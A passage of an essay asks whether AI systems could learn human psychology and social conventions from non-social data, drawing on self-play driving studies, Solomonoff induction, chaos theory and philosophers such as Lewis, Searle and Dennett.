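# Can AI systems learn human psychology and social convention from non-social data?

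## What counts as non-social data and as knowledge of people

Non-social data are training data that neither record people's behaviour nor contain writing meant to describe or address people, such as physics simulations, images of objects and formal proofs. Social knowledge is whatever a system must know to predict people or reason about them. No one has settled whether an AI system could learn from non-social data alone how people think, which customs they follow and what their particular societies are like. Today's language models have a good deal of social knowledge, but they do not settle the question because they got that knowledge from enormous quantities of human writing.

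Suppose two cars are approaching a junction, one on a main road and the other on a side road with a stop line, at speeds that will bring them to the same spot at the same moment. A system that knows mechanics perfectly has to predict which driver will give way. From the cars' masses, speeds, tyres and brakes, it can calculate where each car will end up for every way the drivers might use their pedals, including that they will crash unless one brakes in time. But it can't tell from the equations of motion which driver will brake.

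Human drivers know that a car behind the line at a junction waits. In Britain, The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* requires drivers to stop behind a solid white line at a stop sign, and to give way to traffic on the main road where the line is broken. In New Zealand, the stop line is yellow and the give-way line is white, according to *Intersections with signs*, a page from the national transport agency, NZTA. Drivers at a stop line must stop completely, and mechanics alone doesn't explain why they would do so when the road ahead is empty.

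Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, came close to building this case. They trained simulated cars on a digital map of Tartu, Estonia, without recordings of human drivers, then set up 63 scenes with one car on a main road and another behind a line on a side road. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one behind the line. When the researchers hid the lines, the yielding changed in only one scene. The cars had learned to avoid each other, apparently without using the lines. Nothing in their training rewarded yielding at a line, and the same network drove both cars. The result therefore covers how such agents behave with each other, and predicting a human driver would be a further step.

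Interest in the question comes partly from AI safety. Some researchers hoped to build capable scientific systems that know little about people, and *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, gives one reason: if a system has no model of what people approve of, the fact that its design looks good to people is better evidence that the design is good. Engineers are interested because they want cars and robots that get along with people. Recordings of people are slow to collect, while modern simulators generate 300,000 to 20 million steps of experience per second on one consumer graphics card, according to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026).

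### Three kinds of social knowledge

General psychology covers the patterns of perception, memory, choice and motive that most people share. For example, drivers need a moment to react to what they see, and people forget items from a long list if they hear it only once. A test for this kind of knowledge should use people from places that the training data could not have covered. It should also check whether the system predicts mistakes, such as which items a person will forget, because predicting perfect recall requires knowledge only of the list, not of memory.

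General psychology is hard to separate cleanly from social convention. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) discusses a study of over 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. People generally favoured humans over animals and more lives over fewer, but the strength of these preferences differed between cultures. The direction of the preferences may well be a matter of general psychology, but their strength apparently isn't.

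A convention is a regularity that people follow because others follow it, where a different one would have worked as well. Examples include driving on the left in Britain and which hand people offer in greeting. Leibo and colleagues note that some conventions exist only inside a single family, while others bind a whole society of strangers. To test for knowledge of a convention, an experimenter needs at least two possible communities that are alike except for their convention. A system that gives the same answer for both is guessing, even if it is right about one of them.

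In *NormGym* (2026), language models interact with an environment, try to infer its norms (50 in all) and state what they believe the rules are. These beliefs often include rules that do not exist. Claude Opus 5 frequently listed four or more rules per belief, and 41% of its spurious ones concerned zones or regions. An experimenter who checks only whether a model complies could therefore miss that it has badly misunderstood the convention. *Reading the Room* (2026) separates norms that a community enforces from the private habits of its members. For example, the community might shun anyone who leaves out a smiley face but not care that one member types in lower case. A competent newcomer copies the smiley face and can ignore the lower case. Both tests let the model encounter the community first, whereas a test of learning from non-social data would have to measure what the model expects before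 any such encounter.

Idiosyncratic social facts are particular facts that arose by historical accident, such as a name, an office-holder or a local custom. IANA's *Theory and pragmatics of the tz code and data*, which documents a database that computers use to work out local time, contains good examples. The maintainers renamed the entry Asia/Calcutta to Asia/Kolkata in 2008 because the new city name had long been in wide use. From 1891 to 1911, legal time in France ran five minutes slower inside railway stations than outside them. Questions about such facts are easy to write, but it is hard to make sure that no training document reveals the answer. The safest way is to ask about events later than the data, with enough possible answers that a correct guess is unlikely.

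The junction example involves all three kinds of knowledge. Drivers dislike collisions and react with a delay, which is psychology. The line means that drivers on the side road must wait, which is convention. Local taxi drivers may also have ignored this line for years, which nobody could know without hearing about it or watching them.

Other researchers divide the subject differently. *ZenGen* (2026) sorts social abilities by scale, from one person's mental states, through interaction between several people, to a society's norms, and then splits them into 71 types of task. *Cultural Compass* (2026) sorts norms by whether they hold in every situation or only in some, and by whether they govern language or other behaviour. These divisions are useful for writing benchmarks but less useful for asking where knowledge could come from, because one task can draw on several sources. For example,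 working out what a stranger at a funeral would like to hear may take knowledge of psychology, etiquette and particular facts such as the name of the deceased.

### Grades of data

Data also differ in how much of people they contain. The table runs from least to most.

| Grade | Examples | What a learner could pick up about people |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations and recordings without people | Colliding blocks, images of stars | Little beyond the designers' own choices |
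| Formal material | Proofs, computer code | Notation, names, which problems people cared about |
| Artefacts and maps | Tools, buildings, road maps | Body size, purposes, some of the rules in force |
| Recordings of people without language | Vehicle tracks, silent film | What people do, with the reasons left out |
| Text | Letters, manuals, novels | All three kinds of social knowledge, often spelled out |

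Even the data in the top row usually contains incidental traces, meaning information about people in data about something else. *SHRED* (2026) trains simulated cars, pedestrians and cyclists from starting positions that a program generates, and uses no recorded journeys. But its designers gave each type of road user its own movement, rewards and way of choosing goals, so the simulation includes their assumptions about what a pedestrian wants. Similarly, a physics table with base-ten numerals shows that its makers counted in tens.

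Road maps are harder to classify because they can encode traffic conventions without recording any traffic. The Tartu map that Sisask and colleagues used covers 436 km of lanes and contains no record of anyone driving, but it connects one lane to the next only where a vehicle may legally pass between them. The software plans every route on this network, and 90% of the cars start out pointing in the direction of their lane. A car that keeps to the correct side in Tartu therefore hasn't discovered the Estonian convention, because the map supplied it. The map also stores stop signs and yield signs as one kind of line, so training on it can't recover the difference. The researchers treated all of these lines as yield lines because those are much more common in the city.

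Whether code counts as non-social data depends largely on the file. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) distinguish the formal structure that determines what a program does from the names that programmers choose to convey what it is for. They replaced names such as "check_won" in a Minesweeper program with meaningless ones. GPT-4o had recognised the game in the original, but in the renamed version, which behaves identically, it described updates to a grid line by line and did not identify a game. Across a set of such programs, its score for summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7, while DeepSeek V3's fell only from 87.7 to 76.7. On solutions to programming contests, where variables tend to have names like "a" and "n", GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. GPT-4o also did the grading, so the small differences shouldn't carry much weight, but the large ones fit later work.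 In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that performance generally fell as names became less informative, and that misleading names often drew models towards the false meaning.

Some code, such as a contest solution with one-letter variables, contains almost as little information about people as a proof does, but a payroll system contains a lot. The time zone database is an extreme case because it looks purely technical but is largely a list of government decisions. From 1922 until the Second World War, the United Kingdom put its clocks forward on the day after the third Saturday in April, or on the previous Sunday if that day was Easter. The database format cannot express Easter, so the maintainers entered the exceptional years as separate rules. A system that learned only from those rules would see a few odd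 dates, with no indication that a religious festival explained them.

### How a system learns from data

The simplest way to learn is by prediction. A system receives part of the data and guesses the rest, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve later guesses. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a language model, does this with text. If a system trains on film of falling blocks, its guesses improve as it learns about gravity. Nothing in that training pushes it to learn about human motives, because doing so would not improve its guesses at all.

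In learning from reward, an agent is trained on a score instead of a correct answer. The agent acts, a program scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The agent's policy is the resulting rule for turning observations into actions. Cornelisse and colleagues give their cars one point for reaching their destination, subtract one for hitting something or leaving the road, and otherwise give nothing. Rewards can also introduce social knowledge indirectly. Sisask and colleagues included a penalty for crossing the line at a red light, so if one of their cars stops at red, that behavior comes from the reward its designers chose.

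Self-play is reward learning in which the other agents are copies of the learner. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that self-play is attractive because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, so the situations get harder without anyone having to design them. This works very well in chess, where the aim is to beat any opponent. Drivers also need to agree on conventions, but a copy shares the learner's habits, however strange they are. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that cars rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

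A system's conclusions also depend on its prior, the weight it gives to each hypothesis before it sees the data. Suppose a learner considers two possible rules for the junction, that the side road waits or that the main road does, and assumes that 95% of drivers would comply with either. Its initial odds are 99 to 1 against the rule that the side road waits. Each time it sees a side-road driver wait, the odds in favour of that rule grow by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19. They are about 3.6 to 1 after two sightings and about 69 to 1 after three. Film of falling blocks is equally probable under both rules, so no amount of it changes the odds. The numbers are invented, and the example makes the task look easier than it is by assuming that the learner already has the concept of giving way. Finding the right hypotheses can be harder than choosing between them.

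### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about whether AI systems can learn about people from non-social data tend to conflate three questions: what the data determine in principle, what a realistic learner would extract from them, and how much a little human data would add.

Board games show that what data determine can differ greatly from what a learner can extract. The short rules of chess determine the best result that either side can force from any position. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would gain no information from a program that plays the game out. Yet AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by learning from the rules and self-play, with no human games, and it would be odd to say that it had learned nothing. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue for their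 measure, epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. Limited computation can also hide structure from a learner. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator follows entirely from a short seed, but it looks like noise to a learner with realistic computing power and no access to the seed.

So a system may fail to learn something about people because its data don't settle the matter, or because working out the answer from the data takes too much computation. More computing power might help with the second problem. It doesn't help the learner at the stop line, whose data fit both rules equally well. A few observations of drivers could help that learner more than any amount of extra physics data.

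Cornelisse and colleagues measured what a small amount of human data adds. They fitted a policy to recordings of human driving and used it as a human anchor, towards which training pulls the self-play cars. In symbols, training minimises

L + λD,

where L is the ordinary self-play loss, D measures how far the car's action probabilities lie from the anchor's, and λ sets the strength of the pull. The researchers then put the cars among replayed human trajectories. Cars without an anchor caused a collision in 2.1% of cases, and cars with an anchor fitted to 30 minutes of driving in 0.7%. Ten minutes gave a mixed result: at-fault collisions fell to 1.4%, but collisions of all kinds rose from 2.7% to 3.9%.

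Replayed drivers cannot react, so they are only a rough stand-in for real ones. The baseline also contains some human data. Cornelisse and colleagues took the road layouts, starting positions and destinations for all their cars from logs of real traffic, so even the cars with no human demonstrations trained on journeys that people had chosen to make.

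## Could an ideal reasoner work out human society from physics?

Self-play cars are weak reasoners with a narrow view of the world, so their mistakes don't show that every reasoner would need human data. Philosophers and AI researchers sometimes imagine an ideal reasoner, which considers every possible hypothesis, works out every consequence and has unlimited time. People are made of matter, which follows the laws of physics, so perhaps such a reasoner could start from physics, work up through chemistry and biology to the two drivers at the junction, and predict which of them will brake.

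The argument needs four premises:

1. The total physical facts fix the social facts.
2. An ideal reasoner can recover the laws of physics from a modest amount of data.
3. Those laws, together with non-social data, settle which people exist and what their history has been.
4. The reasoner can turn a physical description of people into a social one.

If all four claims are true, the ideal reasoner needs no human data. The argument fails at the claim about people and their history. The other claims are easier to defend, although some of the best-known defences start from physical facts about people, which non-social data don't supply.

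### Whether physics fixes the social facts

In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) worked out what it would mean for physics to fix facts about a mind. He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl: the mass and charge of each of his particles, his physical history, and what he would have done if things had gone differently. From these facts, that person has to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

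Lewis assumed that P settles these questions as far as anything does, so two Karls who were physically alike in every respect could not differ in their beliefs. He called this "a sort of minimal materialism", partly because it assumes so little. It allows P to include the physics of astral bodies, if there are any, and it doesn't require that anyone be able to state facts about belief in the language of physics.

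Social facts usually involve more than one person. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, conceded that he had posed the problem too individualistically. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery, for example, could match atom for atom, but the genuine one is money because a central bank issued it. The physical facts that determine which note is money therefore include facts about the notes' histories and the people around them.

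The American philosopher John Searle distinguished brute facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks, from institutional facts, which depend on human agreement. Tieffenbach, in a paper on Searle's view, gives the snow on Mont Blanc as an example of a brute fact, and explains that money, kings and borders would not exist if people did not believe in them. Institutions are still part of the physical world, even though they depend on belief. If physics fixes people's beliefs and past events, and those together fix who is king, then physics fixes who is king.

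Some philosophers deny that there is one right answer about what a person believes or means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* begins its account of this view with W. V. Quine's arguments. The view is compatible with Lewis's framework. If two interpretations of Karl are equally correct, they are equally correct for his physical twin, so the twins still don't differ. If physics doesn't settle a question, a reasoner who fails to answer it hasn't missed anything.

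A dualist who thinks that minds vary independently of physics, however broadly physics is defined, will reject the premise. But accepting it commits one to little. Lewis said he was asking how one set of facts determines another, not how anyone could find out about Karl. His all-knowing interpreter dramatises that question. P describes Karl down to the last particle, whereas an actual learner must work with whatever data it has.

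### The falling apple

The laws of physics look like an easier target than Karl, because physicists can write them down in a few lines. The best-known claim about how quickly a reasoner could find them comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a moral about AI. In the story, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern aimed at Earth, at about one change per second. The people in the story have an average IQ of 140 on today's scale. When the flickering stops after six or seven weeks, they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid.

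Scientists spend years studying the grid. One of their two leading theories is that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. When a second grid arrives ten years later, it is consistent with those objects having moved slightly, and physicists start to work out the forces. A third grid gives them information about acceleration and leads them to revise the theory. By the fifth grid, they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

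Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. A superintelligence with a webcam, he claims, would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still rank Newton's theory higher. The number three matters because acceleration only shows up when one compares three positions. If the apple is at heights x₁, x₂ and x₃ in frames that are a time t apart, its average acceleration is

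(x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / t².

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed rebuttal. He accepts that the reasoner would learn a great deal from the first few images. If the apple turns slightly between frames, for example, the points near its centre shift more than those near its edge, and some patterns vanish on one side as others appear on the other. From this the reasoner might guess that it is looking at a solid three-dimensional object. But later frames add less and less. Once the reasoner knows that the apple falls with constant acceleration, it is unlikely to learn much from frame 2,001 that it did not learn from the first 2,000.

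Constant acceleration also has many possible causes. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up, or the ground might pull on everything with the same force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. The visible evidence even counts slightly against Newton, because his theory implies that two apples falling side by side attract each other, yet they do not visibly move towards each other.

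Two apples attract each other, but no webcam could detect it. For 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is a few trillionths of a newton, and titotal points out that a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the laboratory, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. The evidence that favours Einstein over Newton is even harder to get. It came from tiny discrepancies in Mercury's orbit and from starlight that bends by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the sun.

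At the end of his essay, titotal reveals that its two pictures, of an apple and some grass, are computer graphics. The programs that made them contain neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. A reasoner that saw only the pictures could not know this, and would have to take seriously the idea that its world is a simulation with just enough physics to make apples fall.

Some of titotal's points have reasonable replies. One is that simplicity should be measured by how briefly a theory can be stated, whereas titotal measures it by how easy the theory is to program. Einstein's field equations are short for someone who already knows the geometry of curved spaces, and a superintelligence would presumably have explored that geometry for its own sake. Another reply is that real photographs contain much more than the path of an apple. Shadows show where the light comes from, and water droplets bend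 it. The existence of a photograph is also evidence about physics, because someone had to make it and many possible laws of physics would never have produced anyone who could.

This suggests that a superintelligence would learn a lot of physics from hours of varied film that included some of the night sky, but not that three frames would be enough. A summary on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site, makes the smaller claim that a huge team of experts could deduce something like Galileo's account of falling bodies from one or two frames. A later repost of *That Alien Message* reproduces this claim. Even the smaller claim seems too strong, because two positions give a speed but no acceleration.

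This disagreement hardly matters for the question about society. Besides webcam footage, non-social data can include Mercury's orbit, the readings from Cavendish's balance and the spectrum of every star. A reasoner with all of that could plausibly recover the laws of physics, or at least laws good enough for ordinary matter on Earth.

### Simplicity and the cost of an address

The dispute about the apple turns on what it means for one hypothesis to be simpler than another. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, gave a precise answer in the 1960s. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that prints out the data. If someone wrote programs by flipping a coin for every bit, a particular program of length ℓ bits would come up with probability 2^(−ℓ), and Solomonoff took that as its prior weight. A program that is ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts with 1/1,024 of the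 rival's weight. The prior probability of some data x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x. A technical condition, that no complete program forms the beginning of another, keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

The reasoner rules out the programs that predicted new data wrongly and rescales the weights of the rest. If two programs have agreed on everything so far, the ratio between their weights has not changed. The choice of programming language also affects the result, since a language with a built-in command for curved spacetime can express general relativity in a short program. Switching languages changes each program's length by at most a fixed amount. Enough data will outweigh that difference, but three frames may not.

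Solomonoff's reasoner considers every computable theory before it sees any data, so it means very little that relativity is among them. As titotal remarks, a monkey at a typewriter could also write down Newton's equations. The weight that the data give to a theory is what counts.

Yudkowsky uses this idea to estimate the most a reasoner could learn. Each new bit can be expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability, so 20 bits could at best identify one of about a million equally likely hypotheses. A single photograph contains millions of bits, while the laws of physics might fit into a few thousand. On this count alone, a few photographs seem more than enough to identify those laws.

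But a program that contains only the laws of physics doesn't print a film of an apple. To match the data, it has to run a universe, find the camera in it and read out the camera's pixels. Its length is roughly

ℓ(laws) + ℓ(starting conditions and chance events) + ℓ(where the camera is and how to read it).

The camera's address in space and time takes surprisingly few bits to specify. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres, so 268 bits are enough to pick out any one cubic metre. Another hundred would give the time to the nearest millisecond and the rough direction the camera faces. The rest of the program may need many more bits. If chance has played a part in the universe's history, the program has to specify enough of the outcomes to put an apple and a camera at that address. It also has to convert the state of the camera's sensor into an image file.

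A cartoon is a more probable explanation for three frames, because a short program can draw a red disc whose height falls with the square of the time without simulating a universe. Suppose a cartoon program needs 2,000 bits plus 500 for each new scene, and a universe program needs 10,000 bits plus 100 for each new scene. The two are equally long after 20 scenes. After 30, the universe program is 4,000 bits shorter, which makes it overwhelmingly more probable. Real programs would have different lengths, but the crossover would still depend on new scenes that the cartoon program can't already draw, so another thousand films of the same apple would barely help.

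No machine can compute the sum in Solomonoff's method exactly, because some programs never stop running and no general procedure can identify them all. Even with an approximation, a learner can't always extract what the data determine, as in chess. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of finding the shortest route through 200 cities. A map determines the answer, but checking every possible route would take far longer than the universe has existed. Cleverer methods are much faster on many maps, so a huge number of possibilities doesn't prove that a problem is hopeless.

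Simulating matter also takes an enormous amount of computation. An ordinary computer may need 2³⁰⁰ numbers to track 300 quantum particles exactly, even if each particle has only two basic states. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer could avoid this particular problem, but simulating a whole planet would still be a vast computation.

The same essay raises another objection that applies even to very powerful machines. A reasoner can skip steps only by using knowledge it already has, and that knowledge has to come from somewhere. If engineers built a machine with a prior that happened to favour creatures like humans, it might find human society quickly, but the engineers would then have supplied much of the social knowledge themselves.

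### The same laws, many histories

Even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and all the laws of physics would also need information about the current state of the world. The laws determine how one state leads to the next, but not which state the world is in. Laplace included both kinds of knowledge when he described a vast intelligence for which "nothing would be uncertain". As Heninger and Johnson quote him in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, this intelligence knows all the forces of nature and the situation of everything in the universe at one instant.

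Social conventions vary across Earth even though the physical laws are the same everywhere. English speakers call a certain animal a "dog", and French speakers call it "chien". Other examples are the colours of stop lines in Britain and New Zealand, and the slow clocks in French stations. If physical law alone settled any of these things, they would be the same everywhere and always. They are products of historical accident and could easily have been different.

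Data can help only if they correlate with the fact in question. Yudkowsky says this himself in *That Alien Message*: a bit of data carries no information about a quantity if its correlation with that quantity is exactly zero across the worlds that the reasoner thinks possible. As with the film of falling blocks and the stop line, data D that are equally probable whether or not a fact F holds leave its probability where it was:

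P(F | D) = P(F),

and no amount of intelligence changes the result. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* has a homely example. A person says that they have three siblings, and that the first is male and the second female. From that statement alone, a superintelligence can do no better than anyone else at guessing the sex of the third.

One reader of *That Alien Message* argued that an AI can learn nothing about human psychology from a film of a falling rock, because the film seems equally likely to come from humans or from any number of alien species. Another reader replied that the correlation is probably not zero, because the physics of a world limits the minds that can exist in it. Both may be right in the cases that matter, since a film of a rock could be slight evidence for some kinds of mind over others and still be useless for working out which side of the road its makers drive on.

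The film might reveal other things about its makers, for example through three colour channels that suit human eyes, but such incidental clues are easy to misread. In Yudkowsky's story, people notice that the bits come in four groups of eight and immediately conclude that the aliens see four colours. Later analysis suggests that the groups represent more than surface colours.

The reasoner could be given more data about the world, but data complete enough to settle the colour of New Zealand's stop lines would include the lines themselves, the drivers who stop at them and the manual that explains them, and so would be social data. Without people, their writing and everything they have made, the remaining data would be compatible with many different societies.

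An ideal reasoner could in principle work out human society from physics if it knew the exact state of every particle in the universe four billion years ago and the laws of physics were deterministic. These data would not be social, because there were no people yet, but they would fix everything that happened later, much as a short seed fixes the entire output of a pseudorandom number generator.

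The difficulty is that no one could ever collect such data, and a close approximation wouldn't do. Many systems are chaotic, which means that small errors in describing them grow exponentially. An error of size ε becomes roughly ε·e^(λt) after a time t, where λ measures how quickly errors grow. The forecast therefore stays useful until about

t = (1/λ) · ln(E/ε),

where E is the largest error one can accept. Better measurements help only through the logarithm. In a system where errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely buys ten extra days. Heninger and Johnson give the weather as an example: after about ten days, simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. They add that uncertainty on the scale of atoms can grow large enough to affect visible motion surprisingly soon.

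Quantum mechanics may prevent even an ideal reasoner from deriving human society from a perfect description of the early universe. On some interpretations, quantum mechanics involves real chance, so the description would give only the probabilities of what follows. On the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome happens in some branch of reality, so the reasoner would need extra information to say which branch contains the society it is supposed to describe.

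### Simulating evolution

A defender of the argument might settle for probabilities. The reasoner could simulate evolution on many planets like Earth, wait for intelligent species to appear, and count the kinds of society they form. Yudkowsky describes the extreme case, in which a reasoner with infinite computing power simulates every universe with simple physics and searches for Earths. The probability of a society S, given the data D, would be

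P(S | D) = Σ P(S | h) · P(h | D),

where h runs over the possible histories.

Simulating many species could teach the reasoner a great deal about humans. If almost every simulated species that builds fast vehicles also develops a rule about who goes first at a junction, the reasoner can be fairly confident that humans have such a rule. It might also learn that traders tend to invent money, or that crowded species tend to have manners. But the simulations would probably split about evenly between driving on the left and on the right, and they would produce so many different names for a city that none would be common.

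The reasoner would also have difficulty choosing which simulations to count. It can discard planets with the wrong mass or the wrong kind of sun, but those criteria don't show that it should look for the descendants of apes rather than clever birds or octopuses. How much this matters depends on how strongly evolution tends to produce similar minds from different starting points, which nobody knows.

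Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems are hard to predict even statistically. In relatively simple ones, the statistics can often be predicted even when the details can't. For example, the climate of a place is easier to predict than its weather on a given day next year. But some systems can settle into several quite different patterns, depending on how they start, and in others the statistics themselves drift unpredictably. Human history may well be like this, since a language or an empire, once established, affects everything that comes after it. A reasoner can allow for this by starting its simulations in many different ways, and the resulting distribution will reflect the uncertainty but be very broad.

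Simulations that use less computation would have to begin with ready-made agents, and their designers would have to decide what the agents want. Yudkowsky points out a moral problem with the full version. Taken literally, Solomonoff's method would create every possible computable sentient being and trap them all inside the calculation.

A distribution over societies is a very good prior. If the reasoner gives driving on the left and driving on the right about equal odds, and knows that a society will probably choose one of them, a single clear view of a busy road almost settles which one it chose. With a poor prior, the reasoner might need many more observations, or never think of the right hypothesis. An ideal reasoner could therefore manage with very little human data, but the view of the road is human data, and no amount of physics can replace it.

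Yudkowsky's story fits this pattern. Its scientists work out the aliens' physics from the early grids, but they don't begin to guess at the aliens' minds until much later. By then the grids amount to film of the aliens, and the evolutionary psychologists can watch tentacled creatures move objects and make signs, apparently to teach the word "rock".

### From movements to meanings

Even a complete physical description of a society would not identify the promises, kings or traffic offences in it. The reasoner would still have to find them. Several philosophers have argued that this step is difficult or impossible. Their examples prove different things, so this section takes them one at a time.

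In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle imagined trained observers who describe American football using brute facts alone. They notice that bodies in similar shirts gather in a circle at regular intervals, then form lines, which then run into each other. In Searle's view, however many of these regularities they collect, they still haven't described football, because they have no concept of a touchdown, a point or a game.

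The missing concepts depend on what Searle, in *Constitutive Rules*, calls constitutive rules. Some rules regulate behaviour that already exists, while constitutive rules make new kinds of behaviour possible. People could stop at a white line without a rule, but nobody could hold a driving licence without rules under which a piece of plastic counts as one. This doesn't place institutions outside nature. Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, read *Speech Acts* as defending a kind of naturalism, and argue that critics have often misunderstood the role of constitutive connections in it.

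Searle's observers could probably do better than he allows. Teams that are losing near the end of a game take more risks, so anyone who ignores the score will predict their behaviour badly. Good statisticians would look for a hidden quantity that explained the change. They would eventually find something very like points, which jumps whenever a player carries the ball over a certain line and determines which side celebrates afterwards. The example shows that a list of movements is a poor description of a game, but not that a clever observer of those movements would never infer anything more.

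In his essay *Thick Description* (1973), the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz used a smaller example, borrowed from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly close and open their right eyelids. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy might do the same thing to mock the wink, and might practise first in front of a mirror. Film of the eyelids could look identical in every case.

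This argument is convincing against narrow recordings. A system trained only on close-up film of eyelids could predict many movements without learning what a wink is. The argument is less convincing against a complete physical description, which would include the boys' brains, the friend's reaction and whatever they had arranged beforehand. People in the room can often tell a wink from a twitch from much less information.

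Lewis's paper on Karl tries to explain how an interpreter could get from movements to meanings. P includes the paths Karl's fingers follow and the forces they exert, but not the fact that he is signing a cheque. To work that out, the interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that would make Karl's movements reasonable, and that he could plausibly have formed from his evidence and upbringing. The interpreter also looks for a language with finitely stateable rules, in which Karl's sentences normally express what he believes. Lewis lists six constraints of this kind, and the correct interpretation is whichever fits them best overall.

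A reasoner that has never met people may not have these constraints. Lewis took them from the common-sense theory of persons, which he called a mass of platitudes that everybody shares. His principle of charity, for instance, tells the interpreter to credit Karl with roughly the beliefs and desires that "we" would have had in his place. This works well for Karl's neighbours, but a machine with quite different aims would first have to know what humans are like, which is what it was trying to find out.

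Some of the constraints depend less on knowledge of people. Lewis regarded decision theory, the mathematics of choosing the action that best serves one's aims given one's beliefs, as the core of the common-sense theory. A reasoner could derive decision theory without having met anyone, and it could also prefer simple languages to complicated ones. It is hard to say whether such general principles are enough to infer what people want from what they do.

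In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett discusses predicting people by asking what a rational agent with their beliefs and desires would do, which he called the intentional stance. He also considers an objection, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick, that gives a clear example of prediction without understanding. Martians arrive on Earth who are so good at physics that they can predict people particle by particle. They know the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance, and they never think of anyone as having a belief or a desire. They don't need the intentional stance. If having beliefs just means being something that others can predict only by taking that stance, then from the Martians' point of view people would have no beliefs. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, a later discussion, presents this as the worry that the stance is relative to the observer.

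Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern. In his example, a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by phone, and the Martians predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. They would still miss the pattern if they didn't see that he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or that another broker could have placed it, with the same effect on the market.

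Dennett also imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human hear Mrs Gardner answer the phone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating the whole journey, including the braking miles away that prevents a collision, so the human's success looks like magic to it.

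The best reply on the Martians' behalf is that they could find the pattern by physics too. They could calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialled with his other hand, then repeat this for thousands of variations. The results would fall into groups, one of which would contain all the ways of ordering 500 shares. So physics can lead to the social description, but the Martians have no reason to look for it because their predictions are already perfect.

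Limited computing power may push a learner towards social concepts that an unlimited learner could ignore. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, argued in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a response to an early version of Dennett's paper, that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories. A learner that can't track every particle needs such theories, and a variable like "wants to buy shares" greatly reduces the computation it has to do.

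Dennett noticed a flaw in the contest. A Martian who bets against a human is already treating the human as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. He concluded that the Martians might fail to recognise humans as thinkers but could not lack the concepts of belief and desire, because beings that observe, theorise and communicate must apply those concepts to themselves. If that is right, an ideal reasoner could get its first idea of a mind from its own case, but not the idea of a share or a stockbroker. The Martians could observe Wall Street for that, just as Searle's observers could watch the players and Lewis's interpreter could study Karl. A reasoner with only non-social data has no people to observe.

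## How much psychology follows from general principles

An AI system that had never observed people could still study the problems they have to solve. People must find food, avoid injury and act before it is too late, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Creatures that face the same problems often evolve similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, separately evolved eyes with a lens in front of a light-sensitive layer. If minds converge as eyes do, much of general psychology may follow from facts about the world and the limits of brains.

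A theorist can test this idea without simulating evolution. They can describe a problem and the limits on solving it, work out the best solution, and check whether people behave that way. Psychologists have used this method for decades, with some impressive results. These results are the best evidence that a system could learn psychology without people, as long as no human data influenced the derivations.

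### Memory, similarity and sight

In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a method he called rational analysis. The theorist states what a mental process is for, describes the environment it works in, assumes as little as possible about the brain, and derives the best behaviour. The theorist then compares this prediction with experimental results.

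Take memory. Searching it takes time, so a well-designed memory would keep ready whatever it will probably need soon and let the rest fade. Anderson and Lael Schooler estimated this need in 1991 from three records: newspaper headlines, speech addressed to young children, and the senders of Anderson's email. In each record, the odds that an item would turn up again fell with the time t since its last appearance, roughly as

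odds ∝ t^(−d).

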